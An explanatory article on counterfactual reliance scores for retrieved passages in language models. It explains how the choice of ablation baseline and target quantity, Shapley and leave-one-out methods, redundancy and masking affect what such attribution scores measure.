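# How the choice of ablation baseline and target quantity changes counterfactual reliance scores

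## What does a counterfactual reliance score measure?

A counterfactual reliance score measures how much a language model's answer depended on one part of its input. To compute it, an analyst alters that part, for instance by deleting a passage, then runs the model again and measures how the answer changes. The score is called "counterfactual" because it compares the model's behaviour on its actual input with its behaviour on an input it might have had.

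### Where an answer can come from

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds one to the text and repeats. If it always picks the most probable token, it produces its greedy output, which is the same every time for a given input. If it draws tokens at random instead, its answer may change between runs even when the input doesn't.

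In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches passages that look relevant to a question and places them in the context, the text the model reads along with the question. A source is a unit of the context that can receive a score, such as a passage, document or sentence. The model also has parametric memory, the knowledge in its weights that it can use to answer without the context.

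The text of an answer often doesn't show whether it came from the document in the model's context or from the model's memory. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the capital of France. A model answers "Paris" both when the document names Paris and when the document is about the capital of Canada. The source becomes visible only when the document and the model's memory disagree. If the document names Tokyo and the model is instructed to prefer the document, the answer changes to "Tokyo".

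A citation does not show where an answer came from either. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) points out that a model answering from memory can still cite a passage that agrees with its answer. In the four largest of the six models tested, between 89% and 100% of the claims that came from memory carried a citation. An automatic check of whether the passages supported each claim did no better than chance at distinguishing claims from memory from claims drawn from the context. An auditor who wants to know where an answer came from therefore needs to test that directly.

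One such test labels each claim as contextual or parametric. Abbas and colleagues replace a value, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and ask the question again. The claim counts as contextual if the model gives the false value and parametric if it repeats the original. This definition is clear and rests on what the model does rather than on a guess about its internal state. However, between 19% and 24% of the cases got no label because the new answer contained neither value. And since the edit changes every passage that states the value, the label doesn't identify which passage mattered.

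An auditor also can't reliably tell whether a model used the passages by asking the question without them and seeing whether it knows the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, could produce the value without passages for 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues labelled, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

A graded score for each source can represent intermediate cases, such as a passage that raises the probability of an answer the model already considered fairly likely. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) also uses a graded scale, but for the balance between sources. It scores each step of a model's written explanation from −1, where context dominates, to 1, where parametric knowledge does. However, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment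 in RAG with Local Explanations*, found that three models answering open-domain questions used documents in a nearly binary way, with high scores for relevant documents and scores close to zero for the rest. Even then, classifying a document as used or unused requires a numerical threshold.

### The definition

Write $C$ for the full context, $C_i^{b}$ for the same context with source $i$ altered by an ablation baseline $b$, and $T$ for the target quantity. The reliance score of source $i$ is

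$$R_i = T(C) - T(C_i^{b}).$$

The ablation baseline is what replaces the source, and the target quantity is the property of the answer whose change the analyst measures. The score is positive if the target quantity falls when the baseline replaces the source, and negative if it rises, which can happen when the source contradicts the answer.

Four baselines are in use:

- Deletion puts nothing in the source's place, so the context gets shorter.
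- A mask keeps the place but empties it, with a neutral placeholder or by blocking the model's access to those tokens.
- Other text fills the place with a different passage, which may be irrelevant to the question or may contradict the original.
- A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the source and changes its wording.

There are three main targets:

- The probability of the original answer shows how strongly the model still favours the words it first wrote.
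- The new output shows whether the model, free to answer again, writes something else.
- A semantic score measures how far the meaning of the regenerated answer differs from that of the original, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as the same.

For the last two, $T$ is agreement with the original answer. With greedy decoding, agreement is 1 under the full context, and $R_i$ is the share of agreement lost under ablation.

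The idea that such choices define the score predates its use on retrieved passages. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models and showed that three choices define each method: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results as one number per feature. The first choice corresponds to $b$ and the second to $T$. They created more than 60 further methods by recombining the options, so many different numbers could be called "influence".

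### One small case

Suppose the answer is the single token "Paris". With the full context the model gives it a probability of 0.90, and with one passage deleted, 0.45. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the probability, so the score is

$$R_i = \ln 0.90 - \ln 0.45 = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. A halving always costs 0.69 nats, whether from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.02 to 0.01. On the plain probability scale the first of these drops is 0.45 and the second only 0.01.

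The target can also be the new output. If the strongest rival token has a probability of 0.30 after the deletion, "Paris" is still the greedy output and the score is 0. If a rival has a probability of 0.50, the output changes and the score is 1. Deleting the same passage can therefore give a score of 0.69, 0.45, 0 or 1.

The baseline matters as much as the target. With log-probability still as the target, replacing the passage with one that names Lyon might lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.05, for a score of $\ln 18$, about 2.89 nats. Replacing it with a paraphrase might lower the probability only to 0.88, for a score of 0.02. A statement that the answer "relied on passage 3 with a score of 0.69" therefore has no definite meaning without a specified baseline $b$ and target $T$.

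Redundant evidence and unusual inputs can also affect the score. The model still gave "Paris" a probability of 0.45 without the passage, which may come from another passage with the same fact or from parametric memory. Abbas and colleagues suspect that this is why deletion did poorly at telling the two origins apart in their tests, because when evidence is redundant, the drop is small whichever source produced the claim. Part of a drop may also have nothing to do with missing information. Deleting a passage can create an off-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on, and the model may respond differently for that reason. Analysts estimate this effect by making control edits that should not matter, such as removing random text, and measuring how much the score changes.

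### Scoring the old answer or asking for a new one

Most answers run to more than one token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid C, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid C, q, y_{<t}).$$

Fixed-answer scoring, also known as teacher forcing, evaluates this sum under an altered context without having the model generate a new answer. Randl and colleagues first generate an answer from the complete set of documents. They then change the documents, feed the model the original answer token by token, and record the probability of each original token. Even if the changed documents make a different third token more likely, the model still predicts the fourth token with the original third token in place.

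The scored text does not have to be the model's own output. *RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies which code fragments help a model fill a gap in a program. It computes the log-probability of the correct completion and divides it by the number of tokens so that long completions do not weigh more. This measures how useful a fragment is for getting the right result. An auditor who asks why a model wrote something false has to score the false text instead.

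The alternative is regeneration, in which the model answers again from the altered context and the analyst compares the two answers. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a version in which the model writes a new answer for each subset of the sources and a second model, the judge, grades each answer as a whole. Its preferred method is to break the displayed answer into key points and have the judge score how well each source supports each point, which avoids repeatedly judging answers that change. Regeneration better reflects what a user would have seen, but it is slower, and any unreliability in the judge affects the score.

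### Five parts of an attribution question

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes a five-part specification, called a "contract", for recording these decisions. Attribution here means any division of credit for an output among the parts of an input. The right-hand column below shows the contract filled in for an audit of retrieved passages.

| Part | What it specifies | An example |
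|---|---|---|
| Score | The model quantity under explanation | Log-probability |
| What is held fixed | Whatever stays in the input at its real value but receives no credit | The question and the original answer |
| Output | The text to explain | The whole answer, or one claim in it |
| Generation process | How the model produces text | One token after another, left to right |
| Eligible features | The parts of the input that can receive credit | The retrieved passages |

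The second and fifth parts are easy to neglect because, in a model that writes token by token, each word of the answer becomes input for the next. Nguyen describes a practitioner who finds an invented fact in a summary and computes scores over the complete input, including the summary written so far. The summary's own preceding words receive most of the credit, and the practitioner concludes that the source document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The scores correctly identify what helped to predict the next word, but the practitioner wanted to know which part of the document led to the error. To find that, the practitioner should score only the parts of the document and keep the summary up to the error fixed.

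The specification also separates the two procedures of the previous section. Fixed-answer scoring keeps the original answer fixed and regeneration does not, so Nguyen holds that they measure different things and that neither approximates the other. The five parts specify which passages may receive credit but not the ablation baseline $b$, which is what replaces a removed passage, so an audit has to state $b$ as well.

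### One source at a time, or many

Leave-one-out scores each source by altering only that source. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) aims to speed up a version in which the baseline is deletion and the target is the log-probability of the original response. Scoring ten sources this way takes eleven runs of the model, one with every source in place and one for each deletion.

The trouble is that sources interact. Huo and colleagues give the case of an interface declaration and its implementation, two pieces of code that may be of little use apart and decisive together. Subset methods deal with this by measuring the target quantity on many contexts with several sources altered at once. The best known is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let $D$ be the set of all $K$ sources, and let $v(S)$ be the gain in the target quantity when only the sources in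 $S$ are present, compared with none. The Shapley value of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the gain from adding source $i$ to a set that lacks it. The fraction weights the sets so that $\phi_i$ is the average gain over every order in which the sources could be added. The values add up to $v(D)$, the gain from the full context, a property called efficiency. With deletion as the baseline, the leave-one-out score is the bracketed term for the set of all the other sources, which has weight $1/K$ in the sum.

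Two invented pairs of passages illustrate what the averaging does. In the redundant pair, either passage alone raises the answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.90, while in the complementary pair, both passages are needed for the same increase.

| | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither passage | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Probability with one | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Probability with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
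| Leave-one-out score of each (nats) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Shapley value of each (nats) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Leave-one-out gives the redundant passages a score of zero, although together they account for the whole rise, and it counts the same rise twice for the complementary ones. The Shapley value divides the credit sensibly in both cases, but it is the same in both, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether removing one passage would have changed the answer. The better score depends on whether the auditor wants to divide credit or predict the effect of a removal.

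Exact Shapley values need the target quantity for all $2^K$ subsets, 1,024 of them for ten sources, so practical methods approximate them. Randl and colleagues cap the number of subsets at ten times the number of documents. Huo and colleagues run the model on each fragment separately and replace the runs on combinations with a formula that takes little compute. Another subset method, used in *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), fits a linear surrogate, an equation with one weight per source that predicts the target quantity from which sources are present.

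### When two rankings disagree

A drop in nats and a flipped answer have no common unit, so people usually compare scores by how they rank the sources. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools, and 24 of them considered the raw values from different methods not directly comparable. They instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

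Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. For $n$ sources without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of source $i$. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Top-$k$ overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the number of sources that appear in the top $k$ of both rankings, divided by $k$. They pick the top $k$ by the size of the score and ignore its sign, so a source that strongly opposed the answer can be among them.

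Spearman's $\rho$ and top-$k$ overlap can suggest different levels of agreement. Suppose deletion ranks five passages A, B, C, D, E and masking ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four passages move one place each, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, which looks like good agreement. The top-2 overlap is 1, but the top-1 overlap is 0, so an auditor who asks which passage the answer relied on most gets A from deletion and B from masking.

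Spearman's $\rho$ is harder to interpret when the context is long. Liu and colleagues note that in summarisation and question answering, often only a few sources matter to an answer. If eighteen of twenty passages score near zero, $\rho$ mostly reflects the order of those eighteen, which may be mostly noise. Top-$k$ overlap with a small $k$ avoids this problem, but readers need to know the number of sources, $n$, to interpret it. Two random rankings share $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average, so an overlap of 0.5 in the top five is no better than chance with ten passages but well above chance with a hundred.

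## What changes when a source is deleted?

Deletion is the simplest of the four baselines. Its score reflects every difference between the shortened prompt and the original, including differences other than the missing information, so it doesn't show only whether the model would have favoured the answer without that passage. The shortened prompt also differs somewhat from the one the model would have received if the search had missed the passage, because a search component set to return five passages would have returned another one instead.

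### From the context to the score

The procedure has four steps. The details here come from ContextCite, where Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat each sentence as a source.

1. Split the context into sources. A standard program divides the text into sentences. A context from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, has 42 sentences on average. One from TyDi QA, where the context is a whole Wikipedia article, has 166.
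2. Choose what to drop. An ablation vector $v$ records the choice, with a 1 for each source that stays and a 0 for each that goes.
3. Rebuild the prompt. The remaining sentences, joined into one string, go into the same template with the same question.
4. Rescore the original answer under the new prompt by fixed-answer scoring. To score a single statement, the analyst counts only that statement's tokens and keeps the answer up to that point fixed.

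The third step causes most of the side effects. Each HotpotQA document has a title, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues include only if at least one of the document's sentences remains. Deleting the last remaining sentence also deletes the title, so the sentence's score includes the title's contribution.

### What moves when a passage goes

Suppose a prompt contains five passages of 100 tokens each and the analyst deletes the second. The prompt is now 100 tokens shorter, the last three passages each start 100 positions earlier, and the first passage is directly followed by the third. A model that reads from left to right processes the first passage exactly as before, but its internal representation of everything after the gap can change, because each token's representation depends on the tokens before it. Deleting an early passage therefore disturbs far more of the model's computation than deleting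 a late one. AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, stores and reuses the model's results for the text before the gap, which in theory halves the computation needed for leave-one-out and in practice made it about 1.6 times faster.

The remaining passages keep their relative order, but some change position. If the analyst deletes the last of five passages, the fourth becomes nearest the question. Position can matter a good deal. *PICASO* (Liu, Achille and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models favour answers near the end of a prompt, and that reordering the worked examples can move accuracy between chance and the best known results. Its own experiments use state space models, which compress the text read so far into a state of fixed size. Averaging that state over different orders of the passages gave a 10% improvement over the best method that depended on a single order. None of these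 experiments removes a passage, so they don't measure how much of a deletion score comes from the other passages moving.

Numbering is a smaller problem that the analyst can control. If the analyst deletes passage 2 from a numbered prompt, they must either renumber the later passages or leave a gap. Renumbering makes an original citation to passage 3 point to the wrong text, so the citation token may become less probable even if the deleted passage was irrelevant. Leaving citation tokens out of the score avoids this.

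References between sources are harder to repair. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the second sentence removes the fact about Charlie and also makes "he" mean John, so the third sentence becomes false. If the question is who visits San Francisco, the second sentence gets a high score although it doesn't mention the city. This problem usually affects whole passages less than sentences, since passages depend less on their neighbours.

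### How ContextCite turns deletions into scores

Much current work on deletion builds on ContextCite. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw ablation vectors at random, giving each source an independent one-in-two chance of staying. For each vector they record the probability of the original answer, rescaled by a logit transform so that it has no upper or lower limit. They then fit a linear surrogate,

$$\hat g(v) = \beta + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

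and take the weight $w_i$ as the score of source $i$.

In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, they estimated 98 weights from only 32 altered contexts. Ordinary regression can't do this, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit the data equally well. They use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. LASSO works when few sources matter, because the number of altered contexts it needs then grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In tests on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, they counted a source as relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sources was often small, even in long contexts. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of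 the effect, and a linear equation can represent that case well because deleting both had roughly the same effect as the sum of the two separate deletions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate scores in two ways. The top-$k$ log-probability drop deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sources together:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(y \mid C, q) - \log p(y \mid C_{-\text{top }k}, q).$$

A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once. The analyst draws new random ablation vectors, adds up the scores of the sources each one keeps, and uses Spearman's $\rho$ to compare the order of these sums with the order of the actual probabilities. An LDS of 1 means the scores rank every random context correctly. With 32 altered contexts, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients and text similarity.

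Both measures define a source's importance as the effect of removing it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep this definition and both measures, and train a method that uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of random deletions with less compute.

### How AttriBoT makes leave-one-out affordable

AttriBoT keeps the leave-one-out score but estimates it faster. Liu and colleagues reuse stored computations and add two approximations. The first scores whole paragraphs, then scores sentences only within the few highest-scoring ones. It assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA the two had a correlation of 0.97. The second uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer. Scores from a 70-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from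 an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. Together, the techniques can make scoring more than 300 times faster.

The approximations also slightly change what is measured. After the first stage, the analyst deletes a sentence from perhaps two paragraphs instead of ten. In the second approximation, the small model probably stores fewer facts than the large one, so its answer may depend on a passage that the large model's answer does not.

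Comparisons between AttriBoT and ContextCite depend on the test. Leave-one-out cannot lose on $\text{drop}_1$, because it picks the source whose deletion causes the largest drop. The LDS uses the same kind of random context that ContextCite's surrogate is fitted to. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) objects to both measures on these grounds. In its HotpotQA results for Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT had a $\text{drop}_1$ of 92.2 against 45.2 for ContextCite, but a lower LDS, at 0.85 against 0.87. On Llama-3-8B, AttriBoT also had a lower $\text{drop}_1$, at 23.3 against 41.7. Exact leave-one-out could not have lost to ContextCite on this measure, so AttriBoT's approximations presumably caused the difference. Liu and colleagues treat the large model's exact leave-one-out scores as ground truth and grade other methods, including ContextCite, by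 how well they recover the sources with unusually high scores. Neither kind of test can determine which definition of importance an auditor should use.

### One source gone, or half of them

With 98 sources and a one-in-two chance for each, about 95% of random contexts keep between 39 and 59 sources. A context with exactly one source missing practically never occurs. With enough random contexts and no penalty on the weights, the surrogate's weight for source $i$ would approach

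$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[g(v) \mid v_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[g(v) \mid v_i = 0],$$

where $g(v)$ is the rescaled probability of the answer. This is the average effect of adding the source to a random half of the others. Leave-one-out measures the effect of taking it away from all of them. The two agree when sources contribute independently on the scale the analyst uses, and can differ widely when they don't.

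Cohen-Wang and colleagues deliberately weight all altered contexts equally in ContextCite, so its surrogate describes the model's behaviour across all possible subsets of the sources, not just near the real prompt. LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers, also fits a linear surrogate to altered inputs but gives more weight to those close to the original. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values in a similar way, gives the most weight to individual contexts that contain nearly all or nearly none of the sources. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, the sources found with equal weighting had larger top-$k$ drops, especially when the number of altered contexts was small.

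Deleting a random half of the context also causes more side effects than leave-one-out, which creates only one gap in the text. Each surviving sentence has an even chance of having lost the sentence before it, so misdirected pronouns like the one in the Charlie example become much more likely. If the context has only three passages, one random vector in eight deletes them all, leaving nothing between the word "Context" and the question.

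Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few altered contexts to check whether the surrogate predicts them. This check is sensible, but the held-back contexts also keep only a random half of the sources, so an auditor who wants to know the effect of deleting a single source should run that deletion too.

### When two passages state the same fact

Deletion is least informative when several passages contain the same fact. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that any one of them raises the answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.90 and that further copies add nothing. The table gives each copy's score in nats. For simplicity, the second row uses plain log-probability and no penalty on the weights.

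| Score of each copy | One copy | Two copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over random halves | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Shapley value | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Keeping only that copy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When two sources are copies, averaging over random halves gives them some of the credit they lose under leave-one-out. Five copies get much less, because each one matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one random context in sixteen. On average, only one of 32 random contexts lacks all five. LASSO's penalty could easily reduce a weight of 0.04 to zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to become unreliable when many sources contain the same information.

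Repeated facts are common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks of questions about long documents with charts and tables. One benchmark gives the model 15 candidate passages and images per question, and 52% of its questions needed a fact that more than one candidate supplied. Searches for relevant passages tend to return repeated facts because two passages with the same fact are both relevant.

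The next experiment masked facts in six-page inputs by covering the text with grey boxes or a placeholder. This is not pure deletion, but redundancy works the same way. When a fact had a second copy in the input, 76% to 94% of the correct answers from each of the four models survived masking of the annotated location, and 20% to 53% survived masking of every known copy. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers survived the first test and failed the second. Testing only the annotated location would have made it look unnecessary for these answers, although they depended on the fact stated there. The experiment covered only 25 to 32 correct answers about duplicated facts per model, from a selected set of questions, but masking random text of the same area changed far fewer answers.

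Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these inputs with 128 altered contexts. Blocks containing the only copy of a fact had an average best rank of 2.7. When there was another copy, the annotated block fell to an average rank of 13.0 and received about a third of the score. All the copies together scored about as much as a single unrepeated block, so ContextCite's surrogate model had split the score among them. An auditor who inspects only the top five sources could miss all the copies.

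One remedy is to remove all the copies of a fact together, as a single source. This shows whether the answer depended on the fact, but not which copy the model used. If each copy is enough on its own, no combination of removals can show which one the model used. This remedy also requires finding the copies first. Yuan and colleagues built an automatic detector that found 55% of the pages with a copy, and 68% of the pages it flagged contained one.

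### When the model already knows the answer

Parametric memory acts like another copy of the source, except that the analyst can't delete it. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.88 without it, the passage scores only 0.02 nats, even if it states the answer clearly. Abbas and colleagues add that deletion removes support for every possible answer at once and never forces the model to choose between the context and its memory.

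Trinh and colleagues tested this by changing what a model knew. They built a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with a context of six text segments. Three segments came from documents they then used to fine-tune the model (train it further), and three came from documents left out of fine-tuning. They scored the segments before and after fine-tuning. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, another deletion-based method, all shifted downwards. Scores from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations instead of the answer's probability, changed only slightly. The rankings from before and after fine-tuning also differed, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 across methods and models on an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top ranks.

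Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they think a segment that supports the right answer still contributes when the model also knows the fact, so its score should stay high. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same behaviour as merely unintuitive. Their scores are meant to identify what caused the answer, and a source the model didn't need was not a cause in that sense. The second reading is safer for an auditor, because deletion measures the difference a source makes to a particular model, and that difference can change once the model has learned the fact. A score near zero therefore can't show that a passage was irrelevant, or even that the model ignored it.

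### Removing a source and keeping only that source

The last row of the table comes from the reverse experiment, in which the analyst deletes every source except one:

$$R_i^{\text{only}} = T(C_{\{i\}}) - T(C_{\varnothing}).$$

Here $C_{\{i\}}$ contains only source $i$ and $C_{\varnothing}$ contains no sources. Leave-one-out measures necessity, which is whether the answer depends on the source when all the others are present. Keeping only one source measures sufficiency, which is whether that source can support the answer alone. In the Shapley sum, the sufficiency score is the term for the empty set and has the same weight as the leave-one-out term.

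Trinh and colleagues test the top-ranked segments both by keeping only those segments and by removing them, using correct answers as the target. They express each result as a share of the accuracy that the full context adds over no context. On Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, keeping only the segment that AttriBoT ranked first recovered 56% of that gain, but removing it reduced the gain by just 7%. The results for ContextCite's first choice were similar, at 57% and 7%. Keeping only TracLLM's top three of six segments recovered 100% of the gain, and removing them reduced it by 44%. The remaining segments evidently contained much of the same information, which is unsurprising since the researchers had selected all six for their relevance to the question.

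The complementary pair from the earlier example has the opposite pattern because each passage is necessary but neither is sufficient. An auditor should therefore delete a document to test whether withdrawing it would have changed the answer, and delete all the others to test whether that document alone could have produced the answer.

### When little of the context is left

Both the sufficiency test and random halves give the model much less context than it originally answered from, which can change its behaviour in several ways. One is that the answer may improve. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions again using only the sources that ContextCite ranked highest, and its answers matched the reference answers better on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They suggest that the model had sometimes found the right sources originally but misread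 them because of the irrelevant text around them. Deleting a distracting passage can therefore raise the probability of a correct answer and give that passage a negative score, even if it is unrelated to the subject.

The model may also refuse to answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiments of its own, cites work in which altered inputs triggered refusals, and describes the risk as greater when the alteration makes the text less natural. It also cites work in which models still judged the sentiment of a text after researchers had removed every word that expressed it, and answered questions whose inputs no longer contained the necessary information. So a context with little information left doesn't reliably raise or lower the score.

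The instructions in the prompt can affect the score. In some experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues told the model to say so if it couldn't answer from the context. Under such an instruction, deleting the key passage may move most of the probability to a refusal even when the model remembers the answer. Fixed-answer scoring would record a large drop, making the passage look indispensable even though the model was only following the instruction. Generating one new answer from the shortened context would reveal the refusal.

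## What changes when a source is masked?

A mask removes a source's content but keeps its place in the prompt, so the text that follows need not move as it does with deletion. Masking still has deletion's other side effects. A later pronoun can end up referring to the wrong person, and the model can still find the same fact in another passage or in its memory. Masking can also add new side effects, which depend on how the analyst makes the mask.

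### Three operations with one name

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information to each token from the tokens before it. From each token's current state, the layer computes three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. A head compares a token's query with the key of each token available to it, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average those tokens' values.

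Analysts use the word "masking" for three ways of interfering with this process:

- Placeholder text replaces the source's tokens with uninformative ones, such as blanks or "[REDACTED]". The model reads them like any other text.
- Attention blocking leaves the source's tokens in the prompt but prevents other tokens from reading them.
- Embedding overwriting keeps the source's positions but replaces its embeddings with zeros or an average before the first layer.

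Placeholder text works with any model that accepts a prompt, while blocking attention or overwriting embeddings requires access to the model's internal computation. However, a placeholder must have as many tokens as the source to keep the later text at its original positions. Replacing a 100-token passage with a single "[REDACTED]" shifts the later text almost as far as deleting the passage does.

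### Blocking attention in every layer

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that attention blocking can give exactly the same result as deleting a source and leaving all other tokens at their original positions. In their version, the output of an attention head at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j\, e^{a_{tj}}\, u_j}{\sum_{j \le t} \chi_j\, e^{a_{tj}}},$$

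where $a_{tj}$ is the match between the query at $t$ and the key at $j$, and $u_j$ is the value at $j$. The factor $\chi_j$ is 1 for a token that stays and 0 for a blocked one. The argument goes layer by layer:

1. Before the first layer, each embedding depends only on its own token. Tokens outside the source therefore start with the same embeddings as they would after a deletion.
2. In the first layer, setting $\chi_j = 0$ removes the source's terms from both sums. The result is ordinary attention over the remaining tokens.
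3. The rest of the layer processes each position separately, so information from the source can't reach the other tokens there either.
4. The tokens outside the source therefore enter the second layer in the same state as after a deletion. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the probabilities of the answer's tokens are also the same.

The model still computes states for the source's own tokens, but no other token attends to them. For the argument to hold, the mask must apply in every head of every layer and to every later token. Each token also needs at least one token it can still attend to, such as the start-of-sequence token, because otherwise the softmax denominator would be zero.

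The block must also come before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have $e^{a}$ values of 6, 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Blocking the first token before scaling changes the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, as deletion would. If the analyst sets the 0.6 to zero after scaling, the remaining weights add up to only 0.4. That never happens when the model reads ordinary text, so the input becomes off-distribution.

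Masking a source still differs from deleting it because masking leaves a gap in the positions. If an analyst blocks the second of five 100-token passages, the third still begins at position 201, whereas deletion would move it to position 101. A model trained on text without such gaps may react to them. If the prompts are otherwise identical, both methods remove the same content, so the difference between their scores measures how much of the deletion score comes from moving the later text. Before making this comparison, analysts should check that their software doesn't close the gap by renumbering the unblocked tokens.

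Liaw and colleagues use attention blocking because it can be partial. They set $\chi_j = 1 - w$, where $w$ ranges from 0 (no block) to 1 (full block). With $w = 0.5$, the first token's weight in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.43. The answer's log-probability then changes smoothly with $w$, and its derivatives at $w = 0$ help estimate its value at $w = 1$. They aim to estimate all the leave-one-out scores without a separate run for each source. The number of runs depends on the desired accuracy rather than the number of sources, provided the higher-order terms of the estimate shrink fast enough.

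Liaw and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with twelve short passages, one of which stated what colour a heat-sensitive coating turns. Blocking that passage lowered the answer's log-probability the most. The test is only a proof of concept, and they acknowledge that running all twelve blocks directly may be faster than estimating their effects. They note that researchers haven't agreed on how to implement partial masking. A half-blocked passage doesn't correspond to any prompt a user could write, so an auditor should interpret only the estimate for the full block.

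### Blocking attention only during generation

A model usually produces an answer in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt and stores every token's keys and values, then uses them to generate the answer one token at a time. If an analyst saves time by reusing the stored prompt and blocking the source only in the second stage, information from the source still gets through.

Suppose the second passage says that Paris is the capital of France, and the question comes at the end of the prompt:

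1. The model processes the prompt with no block. In an early layer, the question's tokens read the passage and take in information about Paris.
2. In the next layer, the model computes new keys and values for the question's tokens from their updated states, and stores them.
3. The block begins with the first generated token. From then on, new tokens can't read the passage, but they can read the question's stored values, which contain information from it.

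The block does not affect the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token from the prompt's last token, which it processed before the block began. If the answer is the single token "Paris", the reliance score is 0, however much the model relied on the passage. Fixed-answer scoring has the same problem if the block applies only to the answer's tokens.

For longer answers, late blocking will usually make the score too low, by an amount that's hard to predict. It may also distort the ranking by lowering the scores of early passages more, because nearly all of the prompt can attend to an early passage before the block starts, while only the question can attend to the last one. Blocking only some layers or heads also lets information from the source through. Both kinds of partial block can still help a researcher measure how much the answer's tokens draw directly on a source,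 but they don't show what the model would have done without it.

### Which kind of block do published methods use?

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) trace a claim in a long conversation back to the messages it came from. Most of their scores come from attention weights, but they also test ContextCite, blocking attention to sources instead of deleting them. Blocking keeps the claim at the same token positions in all 64 altered contexts. Each altered context requires a new pass over the conversation, so the block presumably also applies while the model reads the later messages, which would make it the full version.

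Even a full block may not remove a source's content from a conversation, because a later message may repeat it. In one example from Tokengeist, an airline agent claims that a customer's travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim depends on an insurance record that the agent looked up much earlier, but between the lookup and the claim, the agent wrote that the customer was eligible. Blocking the record leaves that message in place, so the claim may remain just as probable.

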